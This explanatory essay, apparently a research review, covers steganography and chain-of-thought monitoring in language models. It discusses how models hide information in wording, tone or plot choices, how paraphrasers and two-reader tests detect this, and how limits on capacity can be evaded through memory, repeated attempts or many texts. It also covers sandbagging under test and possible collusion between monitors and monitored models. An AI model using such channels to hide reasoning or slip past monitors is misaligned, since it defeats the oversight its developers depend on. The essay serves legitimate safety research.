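The models writing the texts mostly failed because they were too obvious. GPT-5 was the most successful, but never with a story. It succeeded with texts such as dull official manuals, which the inquisitor found harmless and the critic read as a parody of the state. It's not clear how much of that meaning GPT-5 put there, since the critic sometimes also found banned ideas in texts written only to praise the state.

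According to the settings Ahuja and colleagues describe, these models could reason privately before they wrote, so they did badly despite an advantage that a model writing in one go wouldn't have. But the game is harder than sending a message with an agreed code, because the author and the critic share no key and the author has to guess how two similar readers will interpret the same text. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

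Shared knowledge can help a model hide a message from some readers. In another of the study's games, a player describes a picture and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, can pick it out. Everyone understood about 60% of the clues from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it had the highest overall score. When two players had read the same ten stories and knew it, the stronger models produced 30 to 50% fewer such clues. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture of a turkey by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner understood. Still, the models often referred to a story and gave the picture away in the same clue.

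Ahuja and colleagues also had a system of several model calls write allegories, stories that each stand for one of 27 historical events without naming any of the people or places. The plot carries the information, which is about 4.8 bits for a choice among 27 events. The system worked in two stages, so it didn't write the stories in one go, and the stories weren't meant to be especially subtle. GPT-5 had no private code for reading them, but it identified the right event 93% of the time when told to look for a historical event, and 45% of the time when asked to be a "deep reader" without that instruction.

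## Can a monitor find or remove a message carried by meaning?

Besides reading a text, a monitor can have a second model reword it to destroy any code that depends on the exact words. This defence is called paraphrasing.

### How much gets through a rewording?

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early estimate. A program or a model hid a random string of $n$ bits in the answer to a question, GPT-3.5 reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Suppose the decoder recovers the whole string in a fraction $f$ of cases and learns nothing in the others. The number of hidden bits that get through per answer is then

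$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

where $H(f)$ is the same function as for a noisy yes-or-no choice.

For example, a 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in twenty gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits.

Rewording brought nearly every scheme below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. It did little harm to maths explanations but reduced the quality score by 8% on open-ended requests.

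At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 500-word story would keep about 8 bits. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the senders were programs that could call a model as often as they liked, which gave them a large advantage over a model writing in one go. For example, one scheme got about 2 bits through without looking suspicious, but only by checking each answer and replacing the odd ones with innocent ones. The figure could be too low because the models date from 2023, and newer ones may find better schemes.

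Most of the schemes hid the message in wording or in invented names. One hid six bits in an irrelevant fact at the start of the answer, and at most one of those bits survived paraphrasing. A paraphraser can remove unneeded content as well as wording, especially if it is told to keep only what the question requires.

### What a faithful rewording has to keep

A faithful rewording of a story has to keep its details, so it can't reduce $H(M)$, the entropy of the story's meaning.

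In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compared codes in formatting, wording and meaning. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarize loan applications and, in a separate pass, to predict from the summary alone whether the lender would accept. In their invented data, the lender's decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. Each summary contained the applicant's nationality in one of six codes, but never mentioned it openly.

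The same model without this training then reworded the summaries in two ways. In the light version, it standardized the style and kept every detail. In the heavy version, it tried to disrupt every possible code in the formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| What carried the code | Original | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
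| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of a word | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Added doubts about the applicant | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes, which are semantic, survived the heavy rewording almost intact, even though it replaced more than two thirds of the text's two-word sequences. Zhou and May found that the short messages in their rewritten reasoning also survived ordinary paraphrase better than messages carried by keywords.

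However, each loan summary carried only one bit, and a slant can run through a whole summary. If a rewrite removes the slant from one sentence, the others still show it, so the bit is in effect repeated. A story with ten separate plot choices has less protection. Only two sentences may mention the weather during Marta's crossing, for example, and a careless rewrite could lose that detail.

### What it costs to remove more

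The heavy rewording also changed some of the content it was supposed to keep. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 summaries with their reworded versions. It judged that the light rewording preserved the meaning in 97% of cases and the heavy rewording in 84%. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half".

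Such errors affected decisions. On 2,000 summaries that contained no code, a model trained to judge applications got 67% of the rejections right from the original text but only 59% after the heavy rewording. It also got slightly more of the acceptances right, because the vaguer text left out some of the unfavorable details.

All this damage came from a paraphraser that was meant to preserve the meaning. To remove a semantic code, it would have to change the meaning on purpose. In a loan summary or a chain of thought, changing the meaning would change the facts or the argument that the reader needs.

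But a monitor may be able to remove a message from a story. If a user asks only for "a story", the island, the cello and the storm are all optional, and the monitor could replace each of them at random. The new details would carry no information about the old ones, so the message would be gone, but the user would still get what they asked for.

It is hard to find a paraphraser that is both trustworthy and skilled enough to remove the message. Roger and Greenblatt explain that a trustworthy paraphraser has to be weaker than the original writer, because an equally capable one might read the hidden message and preserve it. But a weaker model may not be able to replace a well-chosen example with another that works as well, or change a plot detail and keep the story consistent. For instance, changing Marta's cello to a clock in the first scene would mean rewriting the concert in the fifth.

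They suggest penalizing the writer for unusual choices, such as illustrating an idea with anything other than the standard example. In fiction, this would reward more of the familiar stories, like those about Elias and his lighthouse. It would shrink the hidden channel only by making the stories more alike, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an original one.

### No collection of clean texts

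A monitor could try to detect a message instead of removing it. In the standard theory, such as Cachin's definition of security, the monitor compares suspect texts with innocent ones. To do this, it needs a collection of texts known to be clean.

Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can assemble a collection of clean traces for a model's reasoning. Choosing the traces would require already knowing which ones contain hidden messages, which is what the collection was meant to reveal. Using clean traces from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

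The same problem limits a monitor that gives a model one prompt a thousand times to learn what it usually writes. The monitor can catch a model that hides a message only occasionally, but if the model hides something in every response, the monitor will mistake the code for the model's normal style.

Many researchers instead ask another model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss a hidden message, because a text that contains one can look ordinary. It can also flag text that hides nothing. For example, OpenAI's o3 has produced strange wording in its reasoning that may be just a side effect of training.

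### Comparing two readers

A hidden message normally has a purpose, so Anwar and colleagues measure the steganographic gap by comparing what a text enables two readers to do. One is the receiver, which knows the code, and the other is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

Both readers get a question $X$ with a correct answer $Y$, first without the suspect text $Z$ and then with it. Let $U_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the best average score that a reader can achieve, where $\mathcal{V}$ stands for all the ways in which that reader is able to use what it sees. The usable information in the text is the improvement in the score:

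$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

This differs from ordinary information in depending on the reader. An enciphered letter contains as much information as the original, but it is of no use to someone who can't decipher it. The gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}}(Z) = I_{\text{rec}}(Z \to Y) - I_{\text{sen}}(Z \to Y)$$

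Its units are those of the score, such as percentage points of accuracy. Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalized gap, which can be compared across tasks:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{\text{steg}}(Z) = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}(Z \to Y)}{I_{\text{rec}}(Z \to Y)}$$

Suppose a story about Marta stands for one of four equally likely messages. Without the story, the receiver and the sentinel each guess correctly 25% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 85% of the time and the sentinel 40%. Their improvements are 60 and 15 points, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means that three quarters of the receiver's improvement is unavailable to the sentinel.

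The size of the gap doesn't show how many bits are hidden. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles the monitor's question, while a long hidden message about something else produces none. The monitor therefore has to ask the right question. Asking about dolls would have revealed nothing odd in Velvalee Dickinson's letters, whereas asking about damaged warships would have revealed that Tokyo had a clear advantage in answering.

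Anwar and colleagues showed this by enciphering the words in some maths and general-knowledge reasoning but leaving the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer to the problem, because the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the text contained a remark about being tested.

### Codewords for heads and tails

Anwar and colleagues ran a codeword experiment in which models had to track a coin through a series of flips and write out their reasoning. They trained one model to reason in plain language, one to use two codewords for heads and tails, and one to use four, including the same two.

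Reading its own reasoning improved the four-codeword model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel was the plain-language model, so the text was almost useless to a reader without the code. The gap fell to 0.29 when the sentinel was the model with two of the four codewords.

The number of unknown codewords doesn't explain the size of the gap. The plain-language model also lacked only two codewords when it read the two-codeword model's reasoning, but the gap there was 0.70. A model that can already decode part of a code can presumably infer much of the rest.

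Anwar and colleagues also found that when they made ordinary models reason for longer about the coded text, the models worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. This could favour the monitor of a model that writes in one go, because the writer has to choose each word immediately, while the monitor can study the finished story for as long as necessary, as the FBI's cryptographers did with the letters about dolls.

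Codewords for heads and tails are easy to guess, though, because they recur throughout the reasoning, exactly where a reader expects "heads" or "tails". A codebreaker has far fewer clues when a desert appears once in a story and stands for an arbitrary number.

The choice of sentinel can also matter. After Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, versions of GPT-4.1 without this training extracted more information from its texts than the newer GPT-5 models did. The researchers suggest that models in the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, or that the newer models' safety training interferes.

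A paraphraser can also be trained to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for doing this and penalized it whenever its rewording changed the receiver's answer. Because the penalty discouraged destroying the content, the paraphraser learned to make the coded reasoning intelligible to the plain-language model, and the gap nearly disappeared. This method exposes the message instead of deleting it, but it requires a receiver that can already decode the message and a question whose answer depends on it.

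### When the tone gives the decision away

The main loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows the difference between a private code and a slant. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B to summarize a loan application and then predict the decision from its own summary. English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, but the model lost reward if it mentioned nationality. It learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and its predictions became about 90% accurate.

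The tone of the summaries clearly conveyed the decision. But the original model, which had none of this training, could predict the decision from the same summaries as accurately as the trained model, with both right 88% of the time. It needed no key, because anyone can tell that a gloomy summary is bad news for the applicant.

The normalized gap was −1 even though the two models scored equally, because the gap compares how much the summary improved each model's accuracy. The trained model gained only 11 points from reading the summary, so it was already right about 77% of the time without it. The untrained model started lower and gained twice as much. The negative value reflects these different starting points and doesn't mean that the untrained model understood the summaries better.

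Neither model could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary (they were right 44% and 46% of the time), although nationality had determined its tone. The summary therefore revealed what the lender would decide but not why. A monitor that checked only for nationality would have found nothing of interest.

A slant may also turn into a code. In an earlier version of this experiment by other researchers, the model first relied on tone, but after much more training it switched to signals that an untrained model read less well. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage.

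They also measured the gap for the six codes they had tested with rewording, this time using a model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries as the sentinel. All six codes produced a positive gap, including the two semantic ones. The code based on a favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts gave a gap of 28 percentage points, and 30 after heavy rewording, so measuring the gap detected a message that rewording had failed to remove.

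This result is weaker evidence of a private code than it looks, because the accepted applicants had the favourable summaries. A reader could have decided correctly by following the tone alone, but the sentinel was right only 72% of the time. It had learned to judge applications from neutral summaries, probably by relying on the finances and ignoring the tone. The 28-point gap may reflect a slant that this particular sentinel missed, rather than a private code.

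The sentinel's training distorted another result. On summaries with coded headings it scored 48%, apparently because their style was unfamiliar. After rewriting them in its own style, it scored 65%, close to the 70% achievable from the finances. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the gap whether a message was deliberately hidden or the sentinel is a poor reader, and they recommend comparing several sentinels.

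### When the comparison is possible

The method works only under three conditions. The monitor must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers. It must be able to measure what they do with the text without real consequences, for example by letting them answer questions in a test environment. The effects must also appear before the test ends. If a message tells its receiver to wait a month before acting, the monitor will find no gap in a test that ends today.

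A chain of thought usually meets these conditions, because the model that writes it is also its receiver. The developer can give the reasoning back to the same model and see what the model does. The method also works for messages between two models that the developer controls.

A story written for an outsider is harder to test. The FBI could read Dickinson's letters, but it couldn't give them to naval officers in Tokyo and measure how much the officers learned. If a model writes a story for an unknown reader who has a private key, the monitor has a sentinel but no receiver. It could use the model that wrote the story as a substitute receiver, but only if that model can also read the code. In the loan experiment, the nationality was untraceable, which suggests that a model can't always recover what it has put into a text.

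A receiver that suspects a test could also deliberately do badly on the question to make the hidden message look useless. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult to do well. Ignoring the text completely would be suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose identity the monitor can keep secret.

### Anthropic's test with reworded reasoning

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to check whether its models depend on hidden content in their reasoning. The test doesn't require guessing what that content might be. One model rewords the reasoning of another that has been through reinforcement learning. The developer then trains two copies of the base model from before that training, one on the original reasoning and the other on the reworded version. If the original wording contained a useful code, the copy trained on the reworded version should do worse.

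The latest published result appears to be in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 reword 9,000 maths transcripts, and the two copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model, after most of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects similar results from the final version.

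This is good evidence against a code in punctuation or word choice that matters for maths, but weak evidence against a code in meaning, because a faithful rewording preserves such a code and both copies can learn it. Maths leaves less room for such a code than fiction does, but Anwar and colleagues point out that even the choice of which approach to try first can carry information.

Performance could also be similar because the base model did not learn to use the code from either set of transcripts. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, some models needed thousands of training steps to learn steganographic reasoning, while Anthropic used only a small amount of training. A developer can check for this by comparing the copy trained on the original reasoning with the model that produced that reasoning. If the copy did not learn the code, it should perform worse.

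A difference between the copies would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have destroyed a code or made an error, such as turning annual expenses into monthly ones.

Anthropic's emphasis seems to have changed in its more recent system cards. The contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, list tests of how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, but not the paraphrase test. Anthropic found the reasoning of Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

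## What could a monitor conclude from a limit on capacity?

A monitor that finds nothing suspicious in a model's text would like to conclude that the model isn't pursuing a harmful plan. If there is a limit on how much a model can hide, the monitor could argue as follows:

1. The plan requires a certain amount of reasoning, or a certain amount of information passed to somebody else.
2. The model can't do that much reasoning, or pass on that much information, without writing it out readably.
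3. The monitor would recognize the plan in the readable text.
4. The monitor has found no such plan, so there probably isn't one.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought. They believe that people can generally read what passes through, since models learned to write from human text.

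They distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that does so only out of habit. Models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" without needing to, and a monitor can catch them that way. But a model may lose the habit, or suppress it once it knows that somebody is reading. The absence of a written plan is therefore strong evidence that the model had no plan only if it would have needed to write one down.

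Suppose the monitor initially thinks there is a probability $q$ that the model has such a plan, and would notice an existing plan with probability $d$. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, then after finding nothing it should believe

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

If $q$ is 10% and $d$ is 90%, the probability falls to 1.1%. If $d$ is 50%, it falls only to 5.3%. A low limit on hidden content helps because it raises $d$, but $d$ also depends on how much hidden content the plan needs and how well the monitor reads.

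### Harm that takes little thought

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms require difficult reasoning. To copy itself to outside computers, for example, a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. But they call this an open question, and they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, especially as people routinely trust models with high-stakes work. A model that already approves payments, for instance, could approve a fraudulent one without an elaborate plan.

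Even when a task requires a chain of thought, the part that matters to the monitor may be missing from it. However, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models struggled to get past a monitor unnoticed on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and colleagues cite this as evidence that hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning, but warn that new training methods or model designs could change that.

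Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an important exception. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose thyroid patients by choosing among ten conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it can't have chosen the diagnosis first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

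They then removed a single detail about the patient and sampled many new answers. If the model is right in a share $p_1$ of samples with the detail and $p_0$ without it, the detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the right answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if accuracy is 50% with the detail and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

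Most of this influence came from the details changing how the model reasoned, even though the model didn't mention using them. Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without the detail, stopped each one where the answer had settled, and added the detail to the prompt. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

These details were harmless and the models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work for anything that a model has to think about over many consecutive tokens, as long as training hasn't taught it to hide its reasoning. If they are right, a monitor that finds no sign of a carefully worked-out plan has good evidence that there isn't one. Finding no sign of a bias is poor evidence that there is no bias, because a bias can depend on a single bit, such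 as the patient's sex as recorded here.

### What five bits per text would allow

For messages, the argument depends on how many bits the sender needs. Suppose a model can hide 5 bits in each text, enough to choose among 32 messages. This figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the limit for stories.

| What the model wants to pass on | Bits needed | Texts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
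| A yes or a no | 1 | 1 |
| One option among 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 26 |
| A paragraph of 500 characters | about 500 | 100 |

The last row uses Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. To compress English that close to the minimum, the sender and receiver need a shared method, which two copies of the same language model could provide. This wouldn't help with a random key, which can't be compressed.

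A limit of 5 bits per text rules out sending a hidden paragraph in one story, but it doesn't limit the total across many texts. A model that writes 2,400 texts a day averages a hundred an hour, which together could carry up to 500 bits. To limit the total, the monitor also has to know how many of those texts can reach the same receiver.

The receiver has to put the pieces together in the right order, which is easy if the texts have dates or numbers. Otherwise the model has to hide a number in each text, and numbering a hundred pieces takes almost 7 bits per piece, which is more than the whole allowance.

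Sending many texts also increases the risk of detection, unless the hidden messages leave the mix of stories completely unchanged. At a relative entropy of 0.3 per story, as in the earlier example of the usual plot option, a monitor that never accuses an innocent writer must miss a single story with a hidden message at least 81% of the time. Relative entropies add up across independent stories, so for 26 of them this minimum falls below 1%. The monitor gains this advantage only by comparing the stories with one another. If it judges each story separately and keeps no record of it, it is about as likely to miss the last story as the first.

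Hidden reasoning is harder to spread over many texts than a hidden message. The receiver of a message can collect the pieces and combine them later. But to continue a hidden calculation, a model needs the earlier text as input, and it normally doesn't have that text in a new conversation.

### When one bit is enough

The number of bits a receiver needs depends on how many possibilities it has to choose between, not on how long or harmful the chosen plan is. If the two sides have agreed on $N$ equally likely plans, the sender needs only $\log_2 N$ bits to pick one. If they have agreed on a single plan and are waiting for the right moment, one bit is enough to signal that the moment has come.

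Copies of a model that share a plan must have got it from somewhere, however. Anthropic considers one possible source in its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. A person could tamper with a model's training data and insert detailed instructions about what to do and how different copies should coordinate. The copies would then already have the plan, and a short signal could start it. Anthropic points out that the model would still have to adapt the plan to circumstances its author hadn't foreseen.

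Several copies of a model could also work out the same plan independently. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 is too weak at silent reasoning to do this often and consistently for a complex plan. The limits on silent reasoning and on messages are linked, because a receiver that can work out more for itself needs to receive less. A limit on messages that seems reassuring for a weak model may therefore not stop a stronger one.

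If the monitor is itself a language model, a single hidden bit could also be enough to ask it for a pass. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, and their judgment is often just a pass or a fail. Anthropic considers such collusion unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours checking transcripts by hand in the most important settings and found few serious misses and no signs of deliberate tampering with scores. They also saw nothing concerning in small tests where a misaligned monitor might have deliberately overlooked another copy's bad behaviour, although a Claude model did most of the grading there too.

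### An upper bound or a failed attempt?

To rule out a hidden plan, the monitor needs an upper bound, a figure the model can't exceed whatever it tries. Opaque serial depth gives an upper bound for reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive it from the network's design, so a cleverer prompt can't raise it. The entropy of a model's plots can serve as the bound for messages, as long as the model keeps to its ordinary mix of plots.

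Neither bound is much practical help yet, because nobody knows whether 11,500 tiny steps are enough to devise a particular harmful plan, or what the entropy of a model's plots is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that their definition allows any circuit of reasonable size, including highly artificial ones. They suggest that developers who use the measure for real decisions should perhaps consider only circuits that experts find natural.

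A failed test doesn't set an upper bound on capacity, though it often gives a lower and more reassuring figure. Karpov's models couldn't calculate covertly when prompted to hide digits in the first letters of their sentences, but they might have succeeded with a different scheme or after training. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, one model learned to do this only after about 10,000 training steps. Karpov acknowledges that his experiments included no fine-tuning, no search for schemes that models might invent, and only one monitor, of medium ability.

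A successful test is easier to interpret than a failed one because it shows that the model can hide at least that much. The available upper bounds are probably far above what models can do, and the low figures come from tests in which a better attempt might hide more.

Karpov concludes that developers don't yet need to monitor for steganographic reasoning caused by prompting, but recommends testing for it continuously because newer models are better at encoding. This conclusion is reasonable given those experiments, but it may already be too optimistic for some tasks, since GPT-5.5 later hid a whole calculation in Schulz and colleagues' packing puzzle with prompting alone.

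Ward and colleagues are more concerned about reasoning that never appears in the text, and urge AI companies to track how much of it their models can do, using tests that are cheap to run. They estimate that the three minutes' worth of human reasoning GPT-5.5 can do silently might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably not enough to decide to collude with other copies. They projected 25 minutes by 2030, which they said would allow much more subversion, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes.

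### What would remove the limit

An upper bound on capacity holds only under the conditions assumed in deriving it. For a model writing in one go, one condition is that it has no private notes. With a notes file, the model could write drafts and save a plan for later conversations instead of working it out again each time.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a memory changes the opaque serial depth if it stores the network's internal states, but not if people can read it. With stored internal states, the model can retrieve old results, work on them and store them again, so the size of the network and the length of the text no longer limit the hidden computation. Anthropic thinks the limits on Opus 4.6's hidden planning probably still apply when a session uses memory, compresses earlier text or hands work to other copies. This depends on whether the model must pass on its plans in text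 that a monitor can read.

Multiple attempts weaken the limit even without notes. If the model, or someone helping it, can choose among 1,000 finished stories, the choice alone can carry about 10 bits, twice the supposed limit. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that the model may be able to carry out every task in its risk scenarios if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic's case for safety therefore depends on the model having to act covertly and succeed on the first try.

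Training can also make text unreadable in ways the bound doesn't account for. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to make it look harmless. Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct pressures. A reward for pleasant answers can change the reasoning before them, because the same network writes both. Over a long training run, even a reward only for correct answers could lead the model away from ordinary English. Such training could let the model use the words between forward passes to carry a hidden calculation, though it doesn't make any single pass deeper.

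Developers may not always notice such pressure in time. In 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes Anthropic used to train Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculated its reward. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

Finally, a different design can give a model much more room for unreadable computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how depth grows, up to a constant factor, in a network with $L$ layers of width $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens:

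| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with unreadable thoughts | $L\,T_{\text{thoughts}}(\log T + \log D)$ |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so its longest hidden path grows with the length of the text. With 62 layers and 600 tokens, that path can have up to 662 stages, compared with 62 in the transformer. The third design feeds the network's internal states back to its first layer as "thoughts" without turning them into words. If people can't interpret those thoughts, each one adds another full run through the layers to the hidden path.

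New designs don't always increase depth. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic method to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, and 11,268 for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so the experts may not account for all of the difference.

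### Anthropic's argument from silence

Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 contains the fullest published version of the argument from absence. Anthropic concedes that no leading model reliably gives a complete account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that if Opus leaves information out of its reasoning text, it can't use that information in long step-by-step thinking. Opus then has to process the information inside its forward passes, where it can do much less.

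The evidence includes the paraphrase test on maths problems and SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and a monitor could read it, and 16% of the time when it wrote no reasoning. Anthropic concludes that the model probably can't covertly design very complex sabotage or send complex plans to other copies of itself through high-capacity steganography.

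This conclusion does not rule out short signals. Anthropic also says it expects, "without direct evidence", that Opus does not hide encoded content in its output generally. That output includes stories, but the paraphrase test covered only reasoning about maths.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the earlier Claude Opus 4 was low, but objected that the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests revealing it. METR thought this unlikely, but the argument from absence can't exclude a harmful inclination that needs no working out. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but disputed the strength of the reasoning in several places.

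Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview was more cautious than the February assessment, which stated that information missing from the reasoning text "cannot be used" in step-by-step thinking. The April version stated that the benefits of such thinking "probably don't include" using that information. On SHADE-Arena, the rate at which the model completed the side task undetected while writing long chains of thought had risen from about zero to 3.8%. Anthropic still considered this low and had moderate confidence that its monitoring would work in most situations.

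The low rate may partly reflect the test's design, which puts the side task in the prompt. Anthropic suspects that it is harder for a model to avoid mentioning an instruction in its prompt than a goal it acquired in training. The evidence from Holtzman and West's stories has the same weakness, since the secrets were also in the prompt. A model whose secret came from training might leak less.

Mythos Preview might also have done badly on purpose, since it can probably tell that it is being tested. Anthropic tried to find better prompts and tested a version trained to refuse less, but neither clearly improved the results. Anthropic didn't fine-tune the model on the side task, because training a model directly against a monitor would probably make it unrealistically good at hiding. It suggests giving a model a hidden goal through training instead, so that the test prompt doesn't have to contain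 the secret.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Several of the report's other claims depend on this one, because observing no sabotage means little if the models could hide it. In September, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 rated the overall risk from misalignment as low instead of very low. The company had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

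A formal argument that a model is safe would need more evidence than this. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing models' dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, to establish that they can't cause a catastrophe without one. Anthropic acknowledges in its February and April assessments that it doesn't have such tests for all the tasks that matter.
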